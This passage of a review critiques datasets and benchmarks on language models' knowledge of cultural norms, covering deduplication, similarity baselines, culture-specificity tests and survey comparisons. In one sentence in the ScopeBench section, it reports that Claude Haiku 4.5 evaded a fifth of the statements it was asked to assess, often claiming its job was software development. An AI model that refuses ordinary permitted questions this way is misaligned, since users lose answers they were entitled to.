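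Norm collections may be especially prone to false matches. Every Norm Base entry follows a pattern such as "In Chinese culture, it is good to...", so even two unrelated norms share half a sentence. If GPT-3.5 generated a norm of apologising to one's boss in private in one answer and in public in another, the filter might well delete one of them, which would hide the model's inconsistency.

Frias tried replacing a similarity score with a model trained to recognise contradictions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.83 on the first set of texts but only 0.53 on texts written separately. Fung and colleagues also used a contradiction model, but to find norms that conflict between cultures, not to remove duplicates.

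### Deduplication by clustering

MANGO collected far more statements than the other projects, too many to cluster all at once. Nguyen and colleagues therefore broke the job into three steps:

1. They grouped similar concepts, so that "tipping", "leaving tip" and "tipping at restaurants" fell together. This turned 32,126 concepts into 4,571 groups.
2. They grouped similar names for cultures, such as "Japan", "Japanese" and "Japanese culture", and so reduced 14,298 names to 1,610 groups.
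3. For each combination of a concept group and a culture group, they clustered the statements.

The clustering method starts with each text in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until all remaining groups are further apart than a set limit. GPT-3.5 then writes one sentence to represent each cluster.

MANGO's limit for merging statements was a distance of 1.5 between vectors of length 1, which can be at most 2 apart. The squared distance between such vectors is 2 − 2 × cosine, so a distance of 1.5 corresponds to a cosine of about −0.13. Norm Base required a cosine of 0.95. If GPT-3.5 had written only two statements about a topic in a given culture, MANGO would almost always have merged them, even if they disagreed. Larger groups are harder to merge under MANGO's version of the method, which keeps big topics from collapsing into a single cluster. Clusters contain three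 statements on average, and the largest contains 141.

GPT-3.5 produced 581,563 distinct statements. Simple filters removed 13 per cent of them, such as those that were too long or named a vague culture like "some parts of Asia". Clustering then reduced the remaining 507,780 to 167,396, a drop of 67 per cent.

The Knowledge Graph shrank far less. Tonga and colleagues started with 38,858 English statements and ended with 37,363, or 4 per cent fewer. In the countries' own languages, they went from 17,043 to 16,709, or 2 per cent fewer.

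The figures can't show whether GPT-4o, which wrote the Knowledge Graph, repeats itself much less than GPT-3.5, because the two teams removed duplicates at different points. While the Knowledge Graph was still growing, the software compared each proposed follow-up action with those already in it, and reused the existing action if the similarity was above 0.8. This removed many reworded duplicates before anyone counted. The 4 per cent also includes malformed statements, so the share of actual duplicates was even smaller.

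MANGO's procedure, on the other hand, made repetition likely. The team ran each prompt five times, and the list of concepts included "tea", "drinking tea" and "tea drinking" as separate entries. GPT-3.5 answered each prompt without seeing its earlier answers, so it could not use them to avoid duplicates.

The Knowledge Graph and MANGO also contain different kinds of statements. The Knowledge Graph could include "If someone buys groceries, they will want to cook" and "If someone buys groceries, they will carry them home" (both invented examples) as separate links, and they wouldn't be duplicates. In MANGO, two remarks about grocery shopping in the same country could easily end up in one cluster.

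### What frequency and coverage mean

Nguyen and colleagues ranked the clusters by the total number of times GPT-3.5 had produced the statements in each one. The cluster on tipping in Japan has a frequency of 9 because GPT-3.5 wrote "Not a common practice" five times and three longer versions a total of four times.

To see whether frequent statements were better, the team had crowdworkers rate 300 statements from the whole collection and 300 from the 60,000 most frequent. The workers scored each statement from 0 to 2 on whether it was real cultural knowledge. The average was 1.53 for the whole collection and 1.59 for the frequent statements. The team took this to confirm that frequency is useful, but the evidence is thin. The difference is 0.06, the workers agreed only weakly, and the team tested statistical significance against an older collection, not between these two sets.

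A frequency of 9 means that one model wrote much the same thing nine times. The nine answers do not independently confirm one another, because they all came from the same training. Frequency also does not measure how many Japanese people follow the norm or how strongly they feel about it. It depends partly on the list of prompts, because a topic listed under three names has three times as many chances to come up as a topic listed under one.

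MANGO's coverage is just as uneven. The collection names about 11,000 cultures, with an average of 15 statements each, but some have thousands:

| Culture | Statements |
|---|---|
| United States | 9,097 |
| "Western countries" | 5,788 |
| Japan | 4,597 |
| India | 3,670 |
| "Middle Eastern countries" | 1,059 |
| Inuit communities | 101 |
| Maori culture | 73 |

There are 125 times as many statements about the United States as about the Maori, which overstates the difference in how many norms they have. Many of the American statements probably exist because GPT-3.5 used the United States as a comparison when describing another country. Some may also be repeats that the clustering couldn't detect. For example, a statement about tipping in the United States and the same statement about "Western countries" count separately, although most readers would consider the first an example of the second.

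The number of statements is therefore a poor measure of how much the model knows about a society, but it is a better guide to what a user of the collection will find. A chatbot that looks up norms in MANGO will usually find something about the United States and often nothing about the Maori.

### Counting the overlap between two countries

Pham and colleagues removed duplicates only within each culture, so Norm Base has no count of repetition between cultures. If GPT-3.5 generated the same advice about apologising to a boss for all six cultures, that advice appears six times. This is reasonable for someone looking up Afghan norms, but it makes the total hard to interpret.

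If country names are ignored, Norm Base could contain anywhere from 34,213 to 155,929 different norms. The lower figure is the length of the British list, the longest of the six, and assumes that every norm on the other five lists also appears there. The higher figure is the total if no two countries share a norm.

Measuring how much the descriptions repeat one another would require matching norms across lists, and the result depends heavily on the method used. Here are two invented lists of advice for visiting someone's home. They are not claims about either country.

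| Iran | Japan | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Bring a small gift. | Bring a small gift. | Identical |
| Take off your shoes at the door. | Outdoor footwear stays in the entrance hall. | Same rule |
| Thank the host before you leave. | On your way out, express gratitude for the invitation. | Same rule |
| Refuse tea when it is first offered. | Accept tea when it is first offered. | Opposite rules |
| Greet the oldest person first. | Wait until someone shows you where to sit. | Different rules |

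A simple measure of overlap is the number of shared norms divided by the number of distinct norms across both lists. A careful reader finds three shared norms. The lists have ten entries in total, so they contain seven distinct norms, and the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43.

Software that recognises only identical sentences finds one shared norm out of nine, or 0.11. With a similarity cut-off of 0.95, it might also match the two rules about tea, which differ by one word, but miss the pairs about shoes and thanks. The overlap would then be 2/8, or 0.25, and one of the two matches would be wrong. A looser cut-off might match every row except the last, for an overlap of 4/6, or 0.67.

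So the same ten sentences can give values from 0.11 to 0.67. The rules about tea are the most interesting difference between the two lists, but neither similarity cut-off captures it.

### Do different models write the same thing?

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of repetition between models, though it isn't about norms. It used 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations with chatbots, such as writing a motto or a product description. It collected 50 responses to each request from each of more than 70 models, and reported on 25 of the models in detail.

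When a single model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its responses was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Responses to paraphrases of the same request also shared phrases word for word. Two models produced the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself", though this is less surprising because both belong to the Qwen family.

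Whether 0.8 is high depends on the comparison. Jiang and colleagues reported a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 between responses to unrelated requests. In one version of the paper, they add that this range is only a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that almost any answers to the same request would beat that comparison, because they share a topic, a language and usually a format, whether or not they contain the same idea. The team wanted to know how similar answers are when they share all of these but express different ideas, such as one metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief.

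They reanalysed responses that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them, and sorted the ideas in two ways. First, an algorithm clustered the embeddings. Second, a language model read 100 responses to each of 15 requests and labelled each response's main idea. Pairs of responses with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.72 by the first method and 0.70 by the second. The share of these pairs that scored above 0.8 was 32 per cent by the first method and 20 per cent by the second.

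This explains much of the original result, but not all of it. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61 per cent of pairs scored above 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is about two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. So the models' answers converge, but much less than a comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

Jiang and colleagues' main example changed in a similar way. They had asked for a metaphor about time and described two clusters of answers, one about rivers and one about weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues relabelled 2,150 responses, they found that 90 per cent used the river, only 3 per cent used weaving, and the rest were spread over many rarer images. The answers did not form two clusters, but they were, if anything, more concentrated on a single image than the original description implied.

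People may favour the river too, since the comparison is as old as Heraclitus. Neither team has human answers that could settle this. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some for three requests, but didn't use the submissions because they suspected that most came from language models.

To study what a single similarity score leaves out, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had people rate 90 pairs of responses for shared meaning. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.42 with those ratings, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. A method that used the same embedding model but matched the responses sentence by sentence reached 0.61. For lists of norms, this suggests matching individual norms instead of computing one score for two whole lists.

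They then compared 18 models. For each of 25 measures, they calculated

*N* = (*D*<sub>random</sub> − *D*<sub>between</sub>) / (*D*<sub>random</sub> − *D*<sub>within</sub>),

where the *D*s are average distances between random responses, between different models' responses to the same prompt, and between one model's responses to the same prompt. If *N* is 1, two models differ no more than two samples from one model. If it is 0, they differ as much as random responses do.

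*N* was 0.91 for embedding similarity and 0.34 for a measure of shared word sequences. Qiu and colleagues conclude that models say similar things in different words. The 0.91 needs some care because the random responses mostly answer different prompts, a comparison that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised. The distances behind it were 0.895 for random responses, 0.176 between models and 0.101 within a model. Two models' answers were therefore about 74 per cent further apart than two answers from one model, although *N* makes this difference look small.

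The study also followed five model families from 2024 to 2026. On most of the measures that changed, a model's answers became more similar to each other but less similar to other models' answers. Asking a newer model the same question twice may therefore add less variety than it did with older models, while asking a second model may add more.

None of these prompts asked for a society's norms, so the figures don't apply directly to descriptions of norms. Unlike a metaphor, such a description can also be right or wrong. A reader might want more variety when five models all compare time to a river, but all five would be correct to report that Iranian passengers should insist on paying. The point about baselines still applies, because two lists of Iranian taxi etiquette would share a country, a topic and a format, and could easily have a high similarity score without a single norm in common.

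### Comparing the overlap with lists written by people

A fair test would give people the same task as the models. Iranians and Japanese people would each write five norms for visiting a home in their own country, and the models would write five for each country. The lists must all be the same length, because longer lists have more chances to overlap. Participants would have to write without access to a chatbot.

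People who know both societies would then match the norms and record opposite rules separately, without seeing which lists came from models or which country each list described. Using a language model as the judge would be cheaper, but Schaeffer and colleagues point to evidence that such judges rate text more highly when it resembles their own.

*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) identifies a mismatch in an earlier study, which compared one model's agreement with itself over two runs to the agreement between two different people. A person who answered twice would probably agree with themselves quite well too. Agreement between two people should therefore be compared to agreement between two models, and agreement between two runs of one model to agreement between two answers from one person.

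Suppose the results, again invented, were as follows:

| Lists compared | Two people | Two models |
|---|---|---|
| Both about the same country | 3 shared norms, overlap 0.43 | 4 shared norms, overlap 0.67 |
| One about Iran, one about Japan | 2 shared norms, overlap 0.25 | 3 shared norms, overlap 0.43 |

The models' lists for Iran and Japan overlap much more than people's lists do (0.43 against 0.25), mostly because the models agree more with one another in general. Lists from different models for the same country overlap by 0.67, compared with 0.43 for lists from different people. The overlap between countries is therefore 64 per cent of the overlap within a country for models and 58 per cent for people, which suggests that models treat the two countries only slightly more alike than people do.

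With enough participants, the same material could also show whether models repeat the right norms. Researchers would compare the share of people who list each norm with the share of model answers that do. If 40 of 100 Iranians mention refusing the first offer of tea and 95 of 100 model answers do, the norm is real, but the model answers make it seem much more prominent than it is to Iranians. Liu and colleagues' study of film plots, in which both GPT-4 and people from four countries wrote norms, comes fairly close to this design.

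## Are the norms particular to the culture named?

The rules that Liu and colleagues had people rate for Iran included "It is disgraceful to kill a child." This rule is accurate for Iran, but it would be equally accurate for Norway or Peru.

A norm is informative about a culture only if it holds there and fails to hold in many other places. Checks of correctness test only whether it holds there. "Taxi passengers should pay the driver" passes for Iran and for every other country with taxis. "Passengers should insist on paying after the driver refuses the money" would fail in most countries, which is why it is worth knowing about Iran. A model could score well on these checks for nearly every country with one list of rules that nobody disputes.

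### Rules from eighty films

Liu and colleagues measured the two conditions separately in their film-plot study. They randomly chose 20 film plots of medium length from English Wikipedia for each of four countries: China, India, Iran and the United States. Three people from the film's country read each plot, with the verbs highlighted, and wrote three to five rules of thumb that they thought their culture would accept. They could choose the judgement in each rule, such as "rude" or "honourable", from a list of 625 adjectives. In all, 88 people took part.

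The model wrote five rules for each plot under each of two prompts. One prompt didn't mention a culture, and the other began "As someone with a [country] cultural background". The paper's title refers to GPT-4, but the model was GPT-4o, as the lead author's thesis shows (Liu (2025), in *A bottom-up framework for cross-cultural evaluation of GPT-4o's social norm biases*).

A second group of 56 people then rated the rules for their own culture, with five raters per rule. They scored accuracy from 1 to 5, and specificity from 1 (common across cultures) to 5 (exclusive to theirs).

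GPT-4o was about as accurate as the human writers. Its average score was the same as theirs for India and Iran, 0.1 higher for the United States and 0.2 lower for China, and no average was below 3.8. The US difference is too small to matter much, whether or not it is statistically significant. The paper says it is not, but reports a p-value of .003, which would normally mean that it is.

People's rules were more culture-specific than GPT-4o's by 0.17 points (p = .037), about 4 per cent of the scale's range. Liu and colleagues describe the model's rules as "significantly less culture-specific", but the difference is significant only in the statistical sense. The human rules weren't very specific either. The averages for every country, for both human and GPT-4o rules, were between 1.7 and 2.8, below the middle of the scale.

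Liu and colleagues found that naming the culture in the prompt made no significant difference to accuracy or specificity when models wrote rules, but it changed GPT-4o's answers when the model rated rules instead. They suggest that names and customs in the plots had already revealed the culture.

Differences in the instructions may also explain part of the gap. The human writers first answered questions about images from their culture, and they were told to write rules in line with practice in their country. GPT-4o's prompt did not include that requirement. GPT-4o was told to write rules that would explain the basics of right and wrong to a computer resembling a five-year-old, and one of the examples in its prompt was "It is rude to curse at people." Both sets of instructions included a warning against generic statements, but asking for the basics and giving that example could also encourage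 them.

The specificity ratings are not very reliable either. All five Chinese raters gave "It is important to study hard in school" the top score for accuracy. Their specificity scores were 3, 1, 4, 1 and 5, so two raters thought the rule was common everywhere and one thought it was exclusively Chinese.

Rating a norm's uniqueness requires knowledge of other cultures. All the raters lived in the United States or Canada, so they probably compared their home culture with North America. An Iranian in Toronto might consider a custom uniquely Iranian because Canadians don't share it, even if Turks and Afghans do. Raters also tended to mark the more specific rules as stereotypes, so a higher score isn't always an improvement.

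### Correct statements about nowhere in particular

Tonga and colleagues found much larger differences in their Cultural Commonsense Knowledge Graph. Two native speakers per country judged whether its if-then statements were correct and whether they were "culturally relevant". That term is misleading, because it meant specific to the country rather than universal or broadly cross-cultural.

| Country | Language of the statements | Correct (%) | Specific to the country (%) |
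|---|---|---|---|
| China | English | 86.9 | 80.8 |
| China | Chinese | 85.2 | 59.1 |
| Japan | English | 88.3 | 72.7 |
| Japan | Japanese | 83.4 | 55.9 |
| Egypt | English | 89.2 | 56.9 |
| Egypt | Arabic | 82.8 | 13.4 |
| Indonesia | English | 81.0 | 40.0 |
| Indonesia | Indonesian | 70.7 | 42.1 |
| England | English | 96.6 | 40.0 |

The Arabic statements about Egypt are the clearest case of statements that were accurate but uninformative. At least 69 per cent were correct but not specific to Egypt, a minimum that assumes every specific statement was also correct. For England, which had the highest correctness score, the minimum is 56 per cent.

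Each country had the same two judges for both languages, so strict judging can't easily explain why Egypt scored 57 per cent in English and 13 per cent in Arabic. Tonga and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o had too little training text in the local languages. Who wrote that text, and for whom, may also matter. English writing about Egypt is often for outsiders and dwells on what they would find unusual, which Egyptians writing for each other have no reason to point out. This would fit England's low score, since much of the English text about England is by and for people who live there, but it doesn't fit Indonesia, where the language made almost no difference.

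Comparisons between countries are less reliable, because each country had its own pair of judges. English judges may have found their own customs unremarkable. The format also lowers the scores, because a chain of actions needs ordinary steps to connect the distinctive ones. For example, cooking a local dish for a wedding still involves gathering the ingredients.

### Guessing which culture a norm came from

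In another test of specificity, Fung and colleagues removed the culture names from norms that NormSage had extracted from television and film dialogue. They gave people who knew two cultures a norm from each and asked which norm belonged to which culture. People were right 80 per cent of the time on average. The score was 91 per cent for Western and Muslim norms, 82 for American and Indian, 74 for American and Taiwanese, and 73 for African American and white American.

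With two options, guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. If people guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, an average of 80 per cent means they knew it 60 per cent of the time. For the two American groups, the figure is 46 per cent.

The pairs were also far from typical, because Fung and colleagues drew ten for each comparison from those that their contradiction model had flagged as conflicting. One norm might be that the bride and groom often don't meet until the wedding day, and the other that they normally meet beforehand. Anyone who has heard that arranged marriage is more common in Pakistan than in Britain can match each norm to its country. The test therefore shows that people can usually tell which norm belongs to which culture once a model has found a contrast. It doesn't show how many of NormSage's norms differ between cultures at all, and the team classed only about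 6 per cent of them as culture-specific.

A correct guess doesn't show that the norm is particular to the culture, either. "Always offer guests food and drink, even if they decline" suggests India over America, but it would fit Iran or Pakistan just as well. A well-known stereotype would also be easy to match to its culture, even if it was false.

### Universal or specific

*ScopeBench* tests whether models can identify which norms are particular to a culture. Its dataset, also called ScopeBench, contains 3,323 norms. The researchers labelled 975 of them UNIVERSAL, drawing on human-rights treaties, medical ethics codes, lists of values and earlier safety tests. The other 2,348 are labelled SPECIFIC and come from 49 countries, some from a survey of people who live there and the rest from existing collections. One is the rule against sticking chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice, which the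 researchers label Chinese.

Three annotators checked each label, and the team discarded 1,022 of 4,345 candidates (23.5 per cent) because fewer than two annotators agreed with the label. Many of the discarded norms expressed a widespread value in a local way, such as customs of hospitality or family respect. Taarof is a norm of this kind. Discarding such cases makes the labels more reliable but removes many of the norms that are hardest to assign to one culture. The remaining norms are spread unevenly, with 388 from Indonesia and four from Iran.

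The researchers define three errors:

- Scope inflation is treating a specific norm as universal, such as telling a Brazilian that nobody should leave chopsticks upright in rice.
- Scope deflation is treating a universal norm as specific, such as describing the ban on torture as a Western custom.
- Scope displacement is assigning a specific norm to the wrong culture.

They tested 21 models from seven families in three question formats. In the first, the model labels a norm UNIVERSAL or SPECIFIC. In the second, it chooses where the norm comes from: the source country, another country from the same region, one of two countries from other regions, "universal" or "none of the above". In the third, it answers yes or no, separately for each of the four countries, to whether the norm is "specifically tied" to that country's culture. For universal norms, all four countries come from different regions.

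The table shows the error rates of three of the models, in per cent.

| Format and error | GPT-4.1 | Llama 4 Maverick | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label: universal norm called specific | 70.0 | 0.5 | 23.2 |
| Label: specific norm called universal | 3.4 | 3.1 | 5.5 |
| Choice: universal norm not recognised as universal | 19.5 | 18.4 | 4.1 |
| Choice: specific norm given to the wrong country | 23.8 | 30.7 | 19.3 |
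| Yes or no: universal norm tied to any country | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Yes or no: specific norm tied to another country | 10.7 | 33.0 | 7.0 |
| Yes or no: source country denied | 52.2 | 34.2 | 57.2 |

The main error changes from deflation to inflation when models answer yes or no instead of choosing a label. Deflation falls from up to 70 per cent to at most 2 per cent, while inflation rises from at most 8 per cent to as much as 33 per cent. Of the 21 individual models, 14 show this reversal. The other seven, including all the Llama and Mistral models, already made more inflation errors than deflation errors when choosing labels.

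Part of the reversal comes from the definitions. In the yes-or-no format, the researchers count inflation whenever a model answers yes for any country but the source. But a model that links the chopstick rule to China and Japan hasn't treated it as universal. The question also makes deflation unlikely, because a model only has to keep answering no. Most models leaned towards no. All 21 answered no for the source country, at rates between 34 and 78 per cent, more often than they answered yes for a wrong one. By that count, the main error in this format was failing to connect a norm with its own culture.

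The labels also combine two ideas of "universal". The researchers define a universal norm as one that binds everybody, whatever the local custom, but the prompt defines it as one that "applies broadly across most human societies". A rule from the United Nations convention on women's rights may bind everyone and still conflict with what many societies expect, so a model that calls it SPECIFIC may be answering the prompt correctly. Another 156 of the universal norms come from Social Chemistry 101, which Fung and colleagues describe as centred on the United States. These problems could explain some of the deflation, but hardly all of GPT-4.1's 70 per cent, since Llama 4 Scout had an error rate of 0.2 per cent with the same norms and prompt.

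High scores are also open to question. The best model matched 98.1 per cent of the labels in the full set, while two trained annotators matched 94 per cent in a sample of 100 norms, after a third person settled their disagreements. A model could get many labels right by recognising the type of text, because the two kinds of norm often read differently. One comes largely from treaties and safety tests, and the other mostly from descriptions of customs.

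### When the false statement may be true

The last part of *ScopeBench* tests whether models object when somebody gets a norm's scope wrong. GPT-5.5 wrote 5,671 statements, each containing one of the three errors, and each of the 21 models was asked whether the statements were accurate. GPT-5.5 then classified the answers as appropriate, evasive or harmful. An answer was harmful if the model accepted the error, or noticed it and gave further wrong information.

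The share of harmful answers ranged from 29.0 per cent (o3-mini) to 51.2 per cent (DeepSeek V3). This range excludes Claude Haiku 4.5, which evaded a fifth of the statements, often on the grounds that its job was software development. Success at labelling norms did not predict success here (correlation 0.09). The three Llama models labelled fewer than 1 per cent of universal norms as specific, but gave harmful answers to more than 70 per cent of statements that presented such norms as belonging to one culture.

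The rates varied enormously with the kind of error:

| Error in the statement | Harmful answers, lowest to highest model (%) |
|---|---|
| A specific norm presented as universal | 1.8 to 17.1 |
| A specific norm given to another country in the region | 41.2 to 70.9 |
| A universal norm presented as one culture's own | 44.3 to 86.5 |

The researchers conclude that models do not reliably identify which norms apply to everyone. A simpler explanation is that many statements of the last two kinds may be true, or nearly true. "In Japan, it is wrong to torture prisoners" is correct about Japan, though it wrongly suggests that Japan is unusual. "In Japan, one must not stand chopsticks upright in rice" counts as an error because the dataset assigns the norm to China, but Japan has the same taboo, also because of its association with funerals. Only the first kind of statement, that everyone in the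 world must follow a local custom, is plainly false, and the models rarely accepted it.

GPT-5.5 was instructed to write statements that made a universal norm sound as if it originated in one culture or was unique to it, so some statements probably claimed exclusivity outright. For the wrong-country statements, GPT-5.5 was given a country from the same region, and the procedure included no check that people in that country lacked the norm.

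The team compared GPT-5.5's verdicts with those of human annotators and two other models, and found good agreement. But the graders were told that every statement contained a deliberate error, so their agreement can't show that the errors were real.

### Norms that neighbours share

Countries with close ties share everyday practices. *BLEnD* (2024) collected questions about daily life in different countries and regions and compared the answers people gave in each place. Apart from Indonesia and its province of West Java, the pairs whose answers overlapped most were the United States and the United Kingdom, and Spain and Mexico.

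ScopeBench's multiple-choice results show the same closeness. GPT-5.4 attributed 11.2 per cent of specific norms to the wrong country from the right region, and 11.7 per cent to one of the two countries from elsewhere. The researchers subtract the second figure from the first and conclude that eight models, including GPT-5.4, showed no preference for the right region. But this comparison does not account for there being two distant countries to choose from and only one neighbour. Per country on offer, GPT-5.4 chose the neighbour almost twice as often, and all 21 models favoured neighbours. The human annotators favoured them even more strongly, choosing the neighbour for 8 per cent of norms and a distant country for 4 per cent, or four times as often per country.

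Some of these choices must be real mistakes, but the yes-or-no format gives a rough limit on how many could be shared norms. GPT-5.4 said yes to a wrong country for 10.1 per cent of specific norms, which were counted as inflated. It accepted at least one distant country for 3.1 per cent of norms and only the neighbour for the other 7.0 per cent. Those neighbour-only cases make up about 70 per cent of its inflation errors, and all of them could in principle be norms that both countries share. They make up only about 35 per cent of Llama 4 Maverick's inflation errors, so norms shared with neighbours can explain much less of its error rate. Some distant matches may be correct too, since Indonesia and Egypt are in different regions of the dataset but share many Muslim customs.

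Whether a shared norm should count as an error depends on the question asked. If the question is which country a law belongs to, attributing a Malaysian law to Indonesia is wrong, and 122 of the specific norms are laws. But in the yes-or-no question, "specifically tied" means that people in the country would be expected to follow the norm, while people in most other cultures would not. By that definition, the right answer about chopsticks is yes for both China and Japan, but the scoring treats the yes for Japan as inflation.

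Penalising such answers could also encourage the opposite mistake. *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), by MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, describes a study that asked eight models the same questions about 170 countries. The questions covered nine subjects, including food, religion and currency. The researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to different answers for each country, to see which countries it treated as similar. Cuisines overlap because neighbouring countries share ingredients and ways of cooking, whereas most currencies belong to a single country. All eight models treated food as if it varied between countries the way currency does. The 80 people who provided the human comparison also ranked national dishes as highly country-specific, so the models' mistake is clearer for everyday food than for national dishes.

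Saffari and colleagues also had native speakers sort the Iranian norms into just two categories, those unique to Iran and those that apply more widely. A custom that Iranians share only with Afghans and Tajiks isn't unique to Iran, but grouping it with the rule against killing children would be as misleading as calling it unique.

It would be more informative to ask about each country separately, without requiring the norm to be unique, and check the answers with people who live there. A norm's specificity would then be the share of countries where it doesn't hold. Regional groupings can't replace these country-by-country checks because, as Eriksson and colleagues point out, the pattern of differences between societies can vary by behaviour. For example, two neighbouring countries may have the same norms about chopsticks but different norms about tipping.

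## Do models get the differences between societies right?

A set of ratings can be accurate for a society without showing what is distinctive about it. Nearly everywhere, people accept talking at a party and disapprove of kissing in a job interview. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* concludes that norms vary far more across situations than across societies.

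### An early test on moral issues

One of the first large comparisons had this problem. In *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, Ramezani and Xu (2023) checked GPT-2, GPT-3 and an embedding model against two surveys about contested moral issues. The World Values Survey had asked people in 55 countries how justifiable they found 19 things, including divorce, casual sex and political violence. The Pew Research Center had covered eight such topics in 40 countries.

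For GPT-2 and GPT-3, the researchers took a sentence such as "In Egypt getting a divorce is" and completed it once with a positive judgement and once with a negative one, such as "ethical" and "unethical". If *P*<sub>+</sub> and *P*<sub>−</sub> are the probabilities the model gave to the last word of each version, the moral score is

log *P*<sub>+</sub> − log *P*<sub>−</sub>,

averaged over five pairs of judgements. A positive score means the model leaned towards approval.

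GPT-3's scores correlated at 0.41 with the World Values Survey and 0.50 with Pew. But each correlation pooled all topics and countries, so a model that had learned only that people object to stealing more than to divorce would get a positive correlation, even if it gave every country the same scores.

The same problem affects a more impressive result. When Ramezani and Xu trained GPT-2 on World Values Survey answers, its correlation for countries left out of training rose from 0.23 to 0.76. GPT-2 may have learned something about those countries, but learning the average rating of each topic could explain much of the increase. For topics left out of training, the correlation reached only 0.51.

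Another, more direct test of differences between countries was whether a model's scores varied most on the topics that divided countries most. GPT-3's scores did not reliably do so. They varied more between countries on stealing than on abortion.

*Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) later used the same two surveys to test newer models. Larger models did not always match the surveys better. Some medium-sized, instruction-tuned models matched them moderately to strongly, while some larger Llama models had near-zero or negative correlations with the views of particular countries.

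### Asking about 90 societies

The Global Study of Everyday Norms, the 90-society survey described earlier, allows a better test because people in every society rated the same ordinary behaviours in the same ten situations. The behaviours include arguing, crying, eating, flirting, reading a newspaper and listening to music on headphones. The situations include a funeral, a job interview, a bus and a party. Each participant rated a random selection of the 150 combinations, or scenarios. Local researchers recruited participants through email, social media and survey companies between July 2023 and May 2024, and the questionnaire was available in 41 translations.

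Eriksson and colleagues asked each model to imagine "a number of people from" a society rating a scenario, and to estimate their average rating to two decimal places without explaining it. They didn't ask the model to play a member of that society, so this tests knowledge rather than imitation.

The researchers first tested GPT-5 and noticed two patterns in its answers. It made societies look too similar, and it was better at telling them apart on behaviours that people consider vulgar. In April 2026, the researchers publicly registered both patterns as predictions before testing GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This makes it much less likely that the patterns are flukes of one model. The developers of all four models have since released newer ones. The researchers used GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 to help prepare the paper, but did not test them.

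### Compression and correlation

A model can be wrong about how much societies differ or about which societies are stricter. Eriksson and colleagues measured the two errors separately for each scenario.

Compression measures the size of the differences between societies. It is the standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies divided by that of the survey averages. A value of 1 means the estimates vary as much as the survey averages do, and a value below 1 means the model makes the societies look too alike.

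Cross-cultural correlation is the correlation, across societies, between the model's estimates and the survey averages. It is close to 1 if the model gives its highest ratings to the societies that accept the behaviour most and its lowest to those that accept it least.

Suppose people in four invented societies rate eating on a bus, and three invented models try to estimate the averages.

| Society | People | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
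|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.5 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| B | −0.5 | −0.2 | 1.5 | −0.2 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.2 | −1.5 | −0.6 |
| D | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Compression | | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Cross-cultural correlation | | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The standard deviation is 1.12 for the people's ratings and 0.45 for Model X's, so Model X's compression is 0.45 / 1.12 = 0.4. Model X's ratings put the societies in the right order, but a traveller who relied on them would expect A and D to be 1.2 points apart when the real gap is 3. Model Y's ratings have the same standard deviation as the people's, but the high and low ratings go to the wrong societies. A traveller who relied on them would expect eating on a bus to be most acceptable in B, where people mildly disapprove of it. Model Z's ratings have both the wrong amount of variation and the wrong pattern across societies.

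Neither measure detects a general leaning towards approval or disapproval. If Model X lowered all four ratings by a point, its compression and correlation would stay the same.

The two measures are also connected in a way that matters for judging the real models. Someone who knows little about how societies differ should keep the estimates close together, because a large difference in the wrong direction is worse than none. Let *k* be the compression and *r* the correlation, and suppose the model gets the overall average right. Its squared error, as a fraction of the error from giving every society that same average, is then

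1 + *k*² − 2*kr*.

This comes to 0.36 for Model X and 2 for Model Y, which does twice as badly as a model that ignores the country. For Model Z it is exactly 1, so its estimates are no better than treating the four societies as identical. The expression is smallest when *k* equals *r*. Sensible estimates should therefore show some compression, and compression is a separate fault only if the model captures the pattern well.

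### How the four models did

| Model | Compression | Cross-cultural correlation | Correlation within a society | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

On average, the models estimated differences between societies at less than half their measured size. They underestimated the differences in 83 to 93 per cent of scenarios, depending on the model. Some of the variation in the survey is due to chance, because each society's average comes from a limited number of people. Correcting for this raised the models' estimates to only 47 to 54 per cent of the measured differences.

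The correlations were low too. Depending on the model, 49 to 66 per cent of scenarios had correlations below 0.30. Even a perfect model's correlation with these survey averages would have averaged only about 0.90, again because of chance. After correcting for this and for inconsistency in the models' own answers, the average correlations were between 0.26 and 0.40.

The formula above gives 0.98 for a scenario with GPT-5's average compression and correlation, which means that GPT-5's estimates would be only 2 per cent better than ignoring the country altogether. The figure is 0.91 for Gemini and 1.00 for Claude. These are rough calculations from averages, and the models did far better on some scenarios than on others. But the calculations suggest that the weak correlation is a more serious problem than the compression. If anything, the estimates varied too much between societies, given how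 weakly they tracked which societies were stricter.

GPT-5 and Gemini, which had the highest correlations, generated hidden reasoning before answering, while GPT-5.4 and Claude ran without it. Reasoning may help, but the four models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

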